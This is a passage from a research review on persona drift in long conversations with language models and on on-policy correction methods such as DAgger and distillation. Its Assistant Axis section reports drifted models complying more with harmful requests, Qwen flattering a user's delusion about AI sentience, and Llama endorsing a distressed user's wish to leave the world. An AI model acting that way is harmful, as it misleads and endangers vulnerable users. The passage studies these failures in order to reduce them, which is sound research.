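Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt's influence lasts in the activations. Two different prompts preceded the same passage of human-written text, so any later difference in activations had to come from the prompts. In trained models from the Pythia and Qwen families, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text and $\alpha$ was 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. The difference therefore fell to 20 to 28% of its size when the text grew tenfold. It shrank more slowly in untrained models with the same architecture, so training seems to speed up the decay. Early in training, adding enough extra attention to cancel the dilution stopped the decay.

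This supports the idea that a prompt's direct influence fades even though its text stays in the context. But most of the prompts were ordinary text, not instructions. Attention weights can also mislead, because some tokens attract a lot of attention without contributing information about the prompt, and later tokens can pass on information they have already absorbed from the prompt.

When Xiang boosted attention to an instruction in multi-turn conversations, compliance tended to rise modestly. A boost that grew with context length did no better than a constant boost of the same average size, so the improvement doesn't show that declining attention caused the drift. In a version of the test that didn't use conversations, the growing boost made models repeat the instruction in their answers.

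*ContextEcho* provides weaker evidence that position in the context matters. A reminder that the model is an AI assistant restored the default manner less well when it was placed in the system prompt than when it was placed in recent messages, by 0.15 to 0.43 points out of 3 for four Claude models. Attention decay would predict this, but the reminder in recent messages also included assistant replies for the model to imitate.

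An assistant can drift through the combined effect of its own earlier replies and fading attention to the system prompt. If the system prompt asks for French and the assistant has replied in French ten times, those replies help keep it in French even if the model hardly attends to the original instruction. One reply in English weakens that effect when the instruction itself already has less influence. *Rhea* (2025) likewise attributes the decline to combined causes: early errors spread, the assistant's own output crowds out the user's instructions, and the model's focus shifts to the latest topic.

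### A map of 275 characters

Attention decay can't easily explain changes in the default persona, which comes mainly from training rather than from a system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* looks for that persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and used five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that a judge model marked as not playing the role, then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

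In all three models, the role vectors varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. On each of the nine directions with the next most variation, it was well away from either end.

To get a more direct measure, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

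$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the vectors for roles it played fully. The position of a reply is the dot product of its average activation with $v$, so a high value means that the model's internal state resembles the default assistant's.

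Researchers test whether the axis affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes. When Qwen was told to be an economist, it normally still introduced itself as a language model from Alibaba. With some steering away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Extreme steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

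The axis seems to exist in some form before assistant training. The researchers also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained, and asked them to complete sentences such as "My job is to". When the models were steered towards the assistant end, their completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from text.

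### The subject matters more than the length

In the drift experiment, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played users who talked to the three open models for up to 15 turns. Each pairing had 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. In coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI, they moved much further towards the other end, whichever model played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so the drift can't have come from losing attention to one.

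The movement is moderately linked to harm. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character also matters. Models playing demons gave more harmful replies than models playing angels, although both characters are about equally far from the assistant.

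To find out what moved the models, the researchers embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and used the embeddings to predict the position of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept models near the assistant end. Models moved away from it when users revealed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed them to describe their own experience.

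The same embeddings explained only about 10% of the variation in how far a reply had moved from the previous one. This counts against a simple form of accumulation in which each emotional message pushes the model a certain distance further from wherever it was, because messages should then predict the movement better than the model's position. Instead, each message seems to lead to its own position. A model whose position didn't depend on its previous one could produce both results if the effects of consecutive messages had a correlation of about 0.55, which is plausible when people stay on one subject.

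But the regression didn't include the previous position as a predictor, so it can't establish that earlier turns have no effect. The user's message also depends on what the assistant has already written. If a warm reply leads someone to confide more, and that message moves the model further, drift accumulates through the user's messages. A direct test would hold the latest message constant and change the history before it. *ContextEcho* did this with its unrelated questions, and the history changed the answers, although the test measured the model's manner rather than its position on the axis.

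### Activation capping

Activation capping prevents a model from moving too far from the assistant end. It works as follows:

1. The researchers compute the axis $v$ for each layer and scale it to length 1.
2. They measure the positions of a large collection of replies, some as the default assistant and some in other roles, and choose a minimum position $\tau$. The best results came from the 25th percentile, which was close to the default assistant's average.
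3. Whenever the model processes a token, they check its activation $h$ in several layers and replace it with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the position $\langle h, v\rangle$ is 7 and the minimum is 10, the formula adds $3v$, which raises the position to 10. If the position is already 12, the formula changes nothing. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so the researchers capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. Since the minimum is near the default assistant's average, capping presumably alters many ordinary replies too.

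Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. However, the 60% figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a character likely to answer a harmful question, so it doesn't measure how much capping reduces gradual drift. The researchers also chose the best setting using the same kinds of tests, which may make the result look better than it would on new tests.

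The evidence for gradual drift consists of a few case studies. In one, a user became convinced they had found a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the signs of distress.

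These replays don't rule out compounding error, because capping began at the first token and therefore also changed the earlier replies. The last reply may have improved partly because the model was no longer reading its own bad replies. Researchers could separate the effects by keeping the drifted history and capping only the final reply.

### Does the axis capture every change of persona?

*ContextEcho* found that moving a model back along the axis doesn't always restore its behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was steered towards the assistant end in increasing doses after a coding session, its position recovered, but the judge's rating of its manner fell by 0.24 points. This counts against using the axis as a complete measure of persona. But the experiment covered only one layer, midway through the network, and four doses including zero, and it didn't check whether steering made the writing worse.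 Capping several later layers might have worked better.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined smaller parts of the internal state using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In Gemma 3 4B, they found two features that help distinguish an assistant describing a character from a model speaking as that character, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature was active in at least 90% of replies for each of four assigned personas, but in only 7.7% of replies without one.

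The exceptions were mostly responses to strong emotion. The other feature was active in 23% of replies to stressed users and 16% of replies to angry ones, but only 4.3% of default replies overall. In such cases the assistant sometimes added stage directions or adopted a theatrical tone. Suppressing the features moved it back towards its usual manner.

The researchers then ran 12 emotional and 12 neutral ten-turn conversations with Gemma and with Llama 3.1 8B. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was active from the first reply and stayed at about the same level. Llama's equivalent feature started at zero, reached the level typical of assigned personas by the fourth turn and then levelled off. In the neutral conversations, both models stayed near zero.

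This pilot was small, and the researchers selected emotional prompts that had already activated the feature in Gemma. Llama also kept repeating safety refusals in three of the emotional conversations, so the internal change doesn't determine behaviour. But the subject of the conversation again made far more difference than the number of turns, and the change in Llama levelled off even though the simulated user kept up the emotional tone.

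Danilov and colleagues also found that assigned personas retain many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the default assistant and from each of the four personas. If the assistant is still present under an assigned persona, this could help explain why such personas fade towards it so easily.

### Inferring which character is speaking

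The axis describes where a model has moved, but not why. One explanation is that the model infers from the conversation which of the many characters it learned in pre-training is speaking. Ko and Geiping summarise the blogger nostalgebraist's version, in which the assistant is a fictional character that developers never fully specified. The model fills in the rest with patterns from pre-training and later training, and the conversation can influence which ones it uses.

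We can write this as

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_c P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{context})\, P(c \mid \text{context}),$$

where $c$ is a character. The first factor is how that character would reply, and the second is how well the character fits the conversation so far. Drift happens when the second factor changes.

Suppose a model begins with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary assistant over a mystical companion, and every turn is twice as likely in a conversation with the companion. The probability of the companion is 7% after three turns, 39% after six and 91% after ten. A change can therefore look sudden even though the evidence builds up steadily. One very unusual message could have the same effect, and several ordinary requests for help with a spreadsheet could reverse it.

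This calculation is idealised, and nobody has shown that models update in exactly this way. But it fits the finding that assigned personas fade faster when users ask for help with tasks, and it fits the speed of some changes in *ContextEcho*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 points after one step of the coding session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Models that barely drifted, such as Claude Opus 4.1, presumably respond less strongly to such evidence.

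The weakness of this explanation is that researchers can attribute almost any new behaviour to a new character after seeing it. The explanation becomes testable only if they specify in advance which character a conversation should suggest, or predict how editing the conversation will change the model's behaviour.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Change to the conversation | Compounding error predicts | Attention decay predicts | Character inference predicts |
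|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text after the instruction | Little effect, since the text contains no mistakes by the assistant | The model follows the instruction less closely | Little effect, since the text suggests no character |
| Replace the assistant's earlier replies with an expert's | Most of the drift disappears | Most of the drift remains | Some drift remains if the user's messages suggest another character |
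| Switch from an emotional subject to a practical one | Earlier mistakes continue to do harm | No recovery unless someone repeats the instruction | The model returns towards the default assistant |

Compounding error could still explain why drift depends on the subject of a conversation. Therapy-like conversations may be rarer than coding conversations in the training data, in which case a model would make its first mistake sooner in them and recover less easily. It would then drift more in therapy than in coding after the same number of turns.

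Gemma's immediate response to emotional messages is harder to reconcile with compounding error, because at the first turn the model has no earlier replies to learn from or repeat. A change in the first reply isn't strictly drift, but it shows that a user's message alone can put a model into the state that Llama took four turns to reach.

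## What is on-policy correction, and when should it help?

On-policy correction lets a model act, then trains it on what an expert would have done in the situations the model reached. It should help when mistakes are easy to repair but the expert's demonstrations don't show how. Theory gives no general reason to expect a gain if the model can learn to copy the expert exactly from demonstrations alone. In a long conversation, the method also needs an expert that still gives good advice after the model has made mistakes, and another language model may not do so.

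### DAgger

The best-known method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert, as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy.

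In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions itself, because a weak learner acting alone may never reach the later steps and so never get advice about them. Li and colleagues, who adapted DAgger to software agents, choose at random before each turn whether the expert or the learner acts, and make the expert's turns less frequent as training goes on.

Suppose an assistant gives a user a good recipe for chickpea curry. At turn 2, the user asks what to buy for a dinner party, and the assistant assumes four guests and lists two tins of chickpeas. At turn 3, the user mentions that ten people are coming, and the assistant answers that two tins will be plenty.

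A round of DAgger leaves this conversation unchanged. The expert reads up to the user's second message and writes, "How many people are coming?" The expert then reads up to the third message, with the assistant's guess still in place, and writes that the list was for four people and that ten people will need five tins. Both replies become training examples. Ordinary demonstrations might include the first reply but would rarely include the second, because an expert who asks about the guests at turn 2 has no wrong guess to correct at turn 3.

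The expert's question never enters the conversation, because the user would answer it and remove the context in which the assistant most needs practice.

### What a single mistake costs

How much DAgger can help depends on the recoverability constant $\mu$. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if someone takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert $\pi^*$ does everything after that. Then

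$$\mu = \max_{t,s,a}\left[Q_t(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_t(s,a)\right],$$

which is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each reply is worth one point, the wrong shopping list costs about one point, since the expert can correct it in the next reply. If an agent deletes the only copy of a user's thesis, no expert can get it back, and $\mu$ may be as large as the number of steps left.

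Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Its expected loss compared with the expert is then at most $\mu T\varepsilon$. Suppose the learner takes the first $k$ steps and the expert takes the rest, so that raising $k$ from $0$ to $T$ moves from the expert acting alone to the learner acting alone. Each time $k$ goes up by one, the learner takes one more step in place of the expert. If the learner's chance of an error at that step is $\varepsilon_k$, the expected loss rises by at most $\mu\varepsilon_k$, and the $T$ increases add up to at most $\mu T\varepsilon$.

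The table shows this bound for an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 5$ | $\mu = T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |

The last column equals $T^2\varepsilon$, the older bound for behaviour cloning, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's when mistakes are permanent. It is much better when mistakes are easy to repair. In the example of the driver and the ditch, cloning had an expected loss of 25 over 50 steps. If the expert can drive straight out, $\mu$ is 1, and a learner with the same 1% error rate in the states it visits itself would have an expected loss of at most 0.5.

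That comparison flatters DAgger, because its $\varepsilon$ covers the learner's own states and is low only if the learner has also learned to recover.

In *Interactive Imitation Learning*, Kakade and Sun explain why repeated retraining should produce a policy that does well in the states it reaches itself. In each round, the learner picks the policy that would have done best on all the data so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader in online learning theory. If the loss is strongly convex, the average loss of these policies, each measured in the states it reached itself, approaches that of the best single policy for all the collected data. At least one of them must therefore do about as well in its own states as the available models allow. Neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss, however, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the last policy is the good one.

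### Why demonstrations are often enough

DAgger's bound is linear in the task length $H$ when $\mu$ is constant, but so is the newer bound for cloning with log loss. With $n$ training episodes, a deterministic expert in $\Pi$, and each step worth up to one point, Foster and colleagues give bounds of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$ for DAgger and $H\log|\Pi|/n$ for cloning. DAgger's bound is therefore lower only if $\mu$ is well below 1.

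Comparing upper bounds can't settle which method is better, so Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Even with $\mu = 1$, there are tasks with two states and two candidate policies where every method loses at least an amount of order $H/n$, whether or not it can query the expert.

For example, suppose one user in 1,000 writes in a rare dialect. The expert always answers these users in the dialect or always in the standard language, but the developer doesn't know which. In 1,000 training conversations, there is a 37% chance that no such user appears. The assistant must then guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses a point in each of $H$ replies. DAgger has the same problem as cloning, because the expert labels only conversations that have taken place. Yet an expert who took over could easily repair the mistake by switching language.

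For models that share parameters across steps and can represent the expert, no method of querying the expert improves on log-loss cloning in general. DAgger can have an advantage when a learner needs a separate rule for each step, because its loss then grows with $\mu H$, while cloning's can grow with $H^2$. This exception matters little for chat assistants, since transformers share parameters across steps.

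The comparison also depends on how we count the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count complete episodes, but an expert who demonstrates a 100-turn conversation has to write 100 replies. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual states instead, and proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels about one state per round can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. A developer who pays experts by the reply may therefore get more from corrections than from demonstrations. But an expert has to read a long conversation before correcting its last reply.

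### When asking the expert does help

Foster and colleagues describe three situations in which interaction can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, even for tasks that demonstrations can teach.

The clearest case for on-policy correction is when recovery is easier to learn than perfect imitation. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, so a learner needs a great many demonstrations to copy it. A learner that can ask the expert questions can instead learn to correct a wrong first action at the second step, which takes only a few episodes. Similarly, an assistant might need thousands of examples to learn the ideal opening question for each user, while apologising for a poor one and asking again is simple to learn.

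Interaction also helps when the expert can score how good each action is. An expert may choose among equally good phrasings in a way that is hard to reproduce. With scores, the learner can tell that the phrasings are equally good and aim for a high score without copying the expert's habits. Foster and colleagues prove that adding such scores to recorded demonstrations doesn't bring the same benefit, because the learner needs scores for its own actions.

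Finally, a learner can explore. In the dialect example, the developer could deliberately start a conversation in the dialect and see how the expert answers, which would settle the question in one test. DAgger doesn't do this, because it visits only the states that its current policy reaches. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are somewhat contrived, so these results show what is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

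Interaction is also preferable when the expert makes random mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues showed that the data needed to clone such an expert can grow exponentially with the task length $H$. If the learner acts and the expert only advises, the expert's mistakes never enter the context. If the expert has a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step, each piece of advice then has an 80% chance of being correct, however late it comes. When the developer knows what the noise is like, the number of rounds needed grows at most with $H^2$. The proof assumes that the expert is equally noisy in every state.

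### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the idea of DAgger to language models. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat the teacher as an expert that the student can consult during training. The student writes a reply. The teacher then reads it and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the objective is to minimise

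$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_i)\big)\right],$$

where the student $\pi_\theta$ writes a reply of $N$ tokens, $s_i$ is the context plus the first $i-1$ tokens of that reply, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The expectation is over contexts and over the replies that the student writes.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates this from the tokens the student wrote. The penalty for a token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the student gave the word "four" a probability of 60% when it guessed the number of guests, and the teacher gave it 1%. The penalty is $\ln 60$, or about 4.1. If both models then give "two tins" a probability of 90%, because that is the right amount for four people, its penalty is zero.

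As in DAgger, the student produces the contexts and the expert provides the targets. The student is also not rewarded for steering towards easier contexts. Agarwal and colleagues ignore how the student's parameters affect which replies it writes, and Thinking Machines train each token only on its own penalty.

DAgger keeps the data from every round, while distillation normally works on fresh text. Distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, whereas DAgger needs only the expert's written reply. Li and colleagues point out that distillation therefore can't use a closed model such as GPT or Gemini as the teacher.

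The order of the two models in the divergence also matters. Cloning and DAgger penalise a student for assigning low probability to anything the expert does. The objective above, called reverse KL, penalises a student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. This lets a small student concentrate on the good replies it can produce, but makes its replies less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice of divergence depends on the task.

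Concentrating on answers the teacher is likely to give doesn't always produce good ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with policies that scatter points around a centre on a plane. A point earns a reward if its vertical coordinate isn't negative. The expert's centre is $(-2, 2)$. A student whose centre must stay on the vertical axis can still match the expert's height, and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A student whose centre must have two equal coordinates ends up at $(0,0)$, a compromise between $-2$ and $2$, and earns the reward half the time. If the horizontal direction represents style and the vertical one accuracy, the second student has lost accuracy by moving closer to the teacher's style. Correction helps a limited student when the features it can't copy are separate from the ones that matter.

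### How reinforcement learning compares

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it usually gives one score for a whole attempt. The table adapts comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Thinking Machines.

| Method | Who writes the context | What the student learns from | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Expert | The expert's next reply | Every token |
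| DAgger | Student, with some expert turns early on | The expert's reply in the same context | Every token |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | A score | Usually once per attempt |

In reinforcement learning, a single score after 80 turns doesn't indicate whether the problem began at turn 2 or turn 60. If every attempt fails, the model may have nothing to learn from. But reinforcement learning needs no expert, so a model can learn to withdraw a wrong guess even if no teacher would have done so. Agarwal and colleagues show that developers can combine reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher by maximising a weighted sum of the reward and the negative divergence from the teacher.

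### Who is the expert at turn 80?

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert knows what to do in any state, even after many bad replies. A careful person might manage this, but paying people to read thousands of long conversations would be expensive. Developers mostly use another language model as the expert, and it is given the same context as the student and may drift for the same reasons.

There is evidence of this within single answers. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher with four billion parameters solved 85.8% of a set of maths problems by itself, while its smaller student solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to finish solutions the student had begun, and it fell further the more the student had written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when the student's attempt had failed. The researchers cut the same attempts at different points,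 so harder problems can't explain why later cuts gave worse results.

The number of turns may matter less than whether the student model has made a mistake. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) tracked the probability a teacher model assigned to a student's actions in multi-turn tasks with tools. The probability dropped around the student's first wrong action, whichever turn that was, instead of changing steadily with the length of the conversation. One reason it didn't change steadily is that the chat format removed the student's reasoning from earlier turns, so the teacher's input contained little of the student's text. A drop in probability also doesn't prove that the teacher's advice is bad, since a good teacher should assign low probability to mistakes.

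A more worrying case is a teacher that goes along with the student's mistake. Thinking Machines show a student answering a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The teacher, which can solve the problem on its own, penalised the phrases where the student began treating the question as pure arithmetic. But it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it. These penalties help training find the original error, but they don't teach the student to recover from it. That would take the kind of expert DAgger assumes, who would have pointed out, even at the end, that the ice had melted.

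Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, describe the resulting trade-off. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of contexts that the student reaches at turn $t$, and $\rho_t$ the distribution used in training. The gap between the training objective and an ideal one at that turn is at most

$$2B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\rho_t, d_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}\left[\epsilon_t(h)\right],$$

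where $B$ limits the size of the loss, TV is a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and $\epsilon_t(h)$ is the error that comes from using the teacher's advice in context $h$ instead of ideal advice. Training on the student's own contexts makes the first term zero but can make the second large. With $B=1$, the bound is 0.6 if the teacher's error there is 0.6. Using the teacher's contexts would lower it to 0.45 if they were at a distance of 0.2 and the teacher's error in them was only 0.05.

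The method therefore has the student write single replies within conversations recorded by the teacher, and trains more on early turns. This makes sense if the teacher is unreliable in later turns. But it doesn't solve drift, because the recorded contexts contain none of the student's earlier mistakes and late turns get the least training.

The choice of divergence affects how much harm a bad teacher does. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study students that learn from several teachers. The ideal student averages the teachers' probabilities under forward KL, the usual objective for demonstrations, but takes their normalised geometric mean under reverse KL. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and one teacher gives the right one a probability of 90%. If a second teacher is unsure and gives it 50%, reverse KL does slightly better, with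 the student giving it 75% rather than 70% under forward KL. If the second teacher has drifted and is confidently wrong, giving it 0.1%, reverse KL does much worse, with the student giving it 9% rather than 45%.

One proposed remedy, from *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), is to train the teacher before distillation, using reinforcement learning, to reach correct solutions from text the student has written. This requires answers that a program can check, so it suits maths better than tone or character.

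Another is to give the teacher information that the student lacks. Kakade and Sun describe a racing car that learned to drive with cheap sensors from an expert that had expensive sensors and more computing power during training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with text. The teacher reads an extra passage $c$, so its probabilities become $\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,s_i)$, and the student learns to match them without seeing $c$. In the curry conversation, $c$ could be a note that ten people are coming and that the earlier list was for four. The teacher could then even be a copy of the student. For an assigned persona at turn 80, $c$ could repeat the system prompt, but the teacher would still read 79 turns of the student's drifted replies.

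## Does training on the model's own conversations reduce drift?

Training a model on its own conversations makes it more accurate over several turns, and small open models can recover most of the accuracy they lose over those turns. The model's own text is useful mainly as context, while the replies it learns from should come from an expert or earn a reward. There is little evidence yet about conversations longer than those used in training, and better accuracy doesn't show that a persona stays stable.

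If compounding imitation error causes drift, training on the model's own conversations should reduce drift more than adding demonstrations would. Experiments with software agents have tested this prediction most directly.

### Software agents with an expert to correct them

Lauffer and colleagues let a student model start fixing a bug, then hand the job to an expert after a random number of turns, up to 30. Nobody tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found it and wrote a working fix. The researchers keep only runs whose final program passes its tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns. They call these runs on-policy expert corrections.

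The larger student model had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before this training, the student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs raised it to 39.0%. The same expert supplied both kinds of data, and the better result came from fewer runs, so neither a better teacher nor more data explains the difference.

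Training the student to copy its own turns hurt its performance. When the researchers also trained on the student's part of the corrected runs, success fell from 40.0% in their best model to 31.8%, close to the student's starting level. Training this student only on its own successful runs made it much worse. One reason may be that a run can pass its tests despite bad habits, such as reading the same file repeatedly. Removing runs with such loops improved the result by 3.6 points.

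Li and colleagues compared their version of DAgger, which mixes student and teacher turns, with other training methods. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved. All the students had the same teacher, a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
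| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Ordinary demonstrations account for over 70% of the best method's total gain. The smaller student solved about 20 more problems when trained on mixed turns than when trained on demonstrations, and the larger one solved about 30 more. Extra demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap. On a sample of 100 problems, the 4B student levelled off at about 20% as the number of demonstrations grew, but it reached 26% with the same amount of mixed data.

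There is also some evidence that the method works for the reason given in the theory. Li and colleagues measured how far the 4B student's probabilities diverged from the teacher's in contexts the student itself had reached. With fine-tuning, this divergence fell to about 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

On-policy distillation, where the student acts alone, did worse than the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students getting stuck early, which leaves the teacher giving feedback on runs that can no longer succeed. But the two methods also use different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

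### Starting with short runs

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in simulated households, a web shop and science experiments, with a limit of 15 or 30 turns per task. The divergence between student and teacher grew with each turn. When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation, the divergence also grew during training, and the student's success rate fell to 0.2%.

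Their remedy is to lengthen the student's part of the task gradually. In one version, the student plays only the first $k$ turns, with

$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor,$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps so far and $\eta$ sets the pace. With $k_{\text{start}}=1$ and $\eta=2$, the student gets one more turn after every two steps. In the other version, the teacher plays the opening of a run it has already completed successfully, and the student takes over near the end. The takeover point then moves back towards the start.

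With either version, the small student's average success rate rose to between 18 and 19%. The teacher and the objective stayed the same, so the gain comes from introducing longer runs gradually. But the baseline was a training run that had failed completely. A four-billion-parameter student, which did not collapse, improved only from 27.6% to between 27.9 and 29.5%, close to the teacher's 30.3%. Gradual lengthening seems to help most when the student is too weak to stay on track for long.

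A separate experiment on household tasks compared learning from demonstrations with learning from the student's own runs. The teacher was a 7B model that had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. A 3B student solved 32% of the tasks after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 66% after on-policy distillation, and 78% or 81% when the runs were gradually lengthened. Distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities, so we can't credit the rise from 32% to 66% solely to training on the student's own runs.

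The students also beat the teacher on 121 hard tasks, scoring up to 20.7% against its 6.6%. The researchers had selected tasks that the teacher failed, which makes this result less impressive. Students trained by ordinary distillation also beat the teacher on these tasks.

Wang and colleagues say that the teacher's outputs become unreliable as errors accumulate, but they don't determine whether the divergence grows for that reason or because the student can't copy good outputs. Either way, gradual lengthening only postpones the problem, because by the end of training the teacher's input again includes long histories full of the student's mistakes.

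### A teacher that sees everything at once

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) avoids this problem for conversations by giving the teacher a different context from the student's. The student answers after several turns, with its own earlier replies in its context. The teacher is the same model before training, and it reads all of the user's facts in one message.

In the fence conversation, the teacher would be given the fence's height from the start and would never be shown the student's guess of 60 square metres. The teacher can serve as an expert that has not drifted, because it has had no conversation in which to drift. It doesn't need to be a stronger model, since the same model usually solves these problems when given all the information at once.

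Write $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for the user's messages, $m_1, \dots, m_{N-1}$ for the student's replies and $q$ for the single message containing all the facts. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u_1, m_1, \dots, u_N, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The loss covers only the final answer. At earlier turns, the teacher would know facts the user hadn't revealed yet, and copying it would teach the student to guess.

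Before this stage, the researchers fine-tune the model to wait or ask for missing facts until it has enough information. The table shows the percentage of sharded maths problems answered correctly.

| Model | One message, before training | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | One message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
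| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 |

After training, the models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on single messages by 7.6 points and OLMo 2's by 4.4.

An ablation with Llama 3.1 8B separates the causes better than most. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the single-message teacher, with prewritten earlier replies in the student's context, raised it to 60.0%. Having the student write those replies itself raised it to 71.7%. This last step changed only the source of the earlier replies, so the 11.7-point gain is good evidence that on-policy contexts matter. It accounts for a bit less than half of the total improvement.

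Standard distillation from a larger outside teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%. The teacher was only 44.7% accurate in such conversations, so it was far from an expert.

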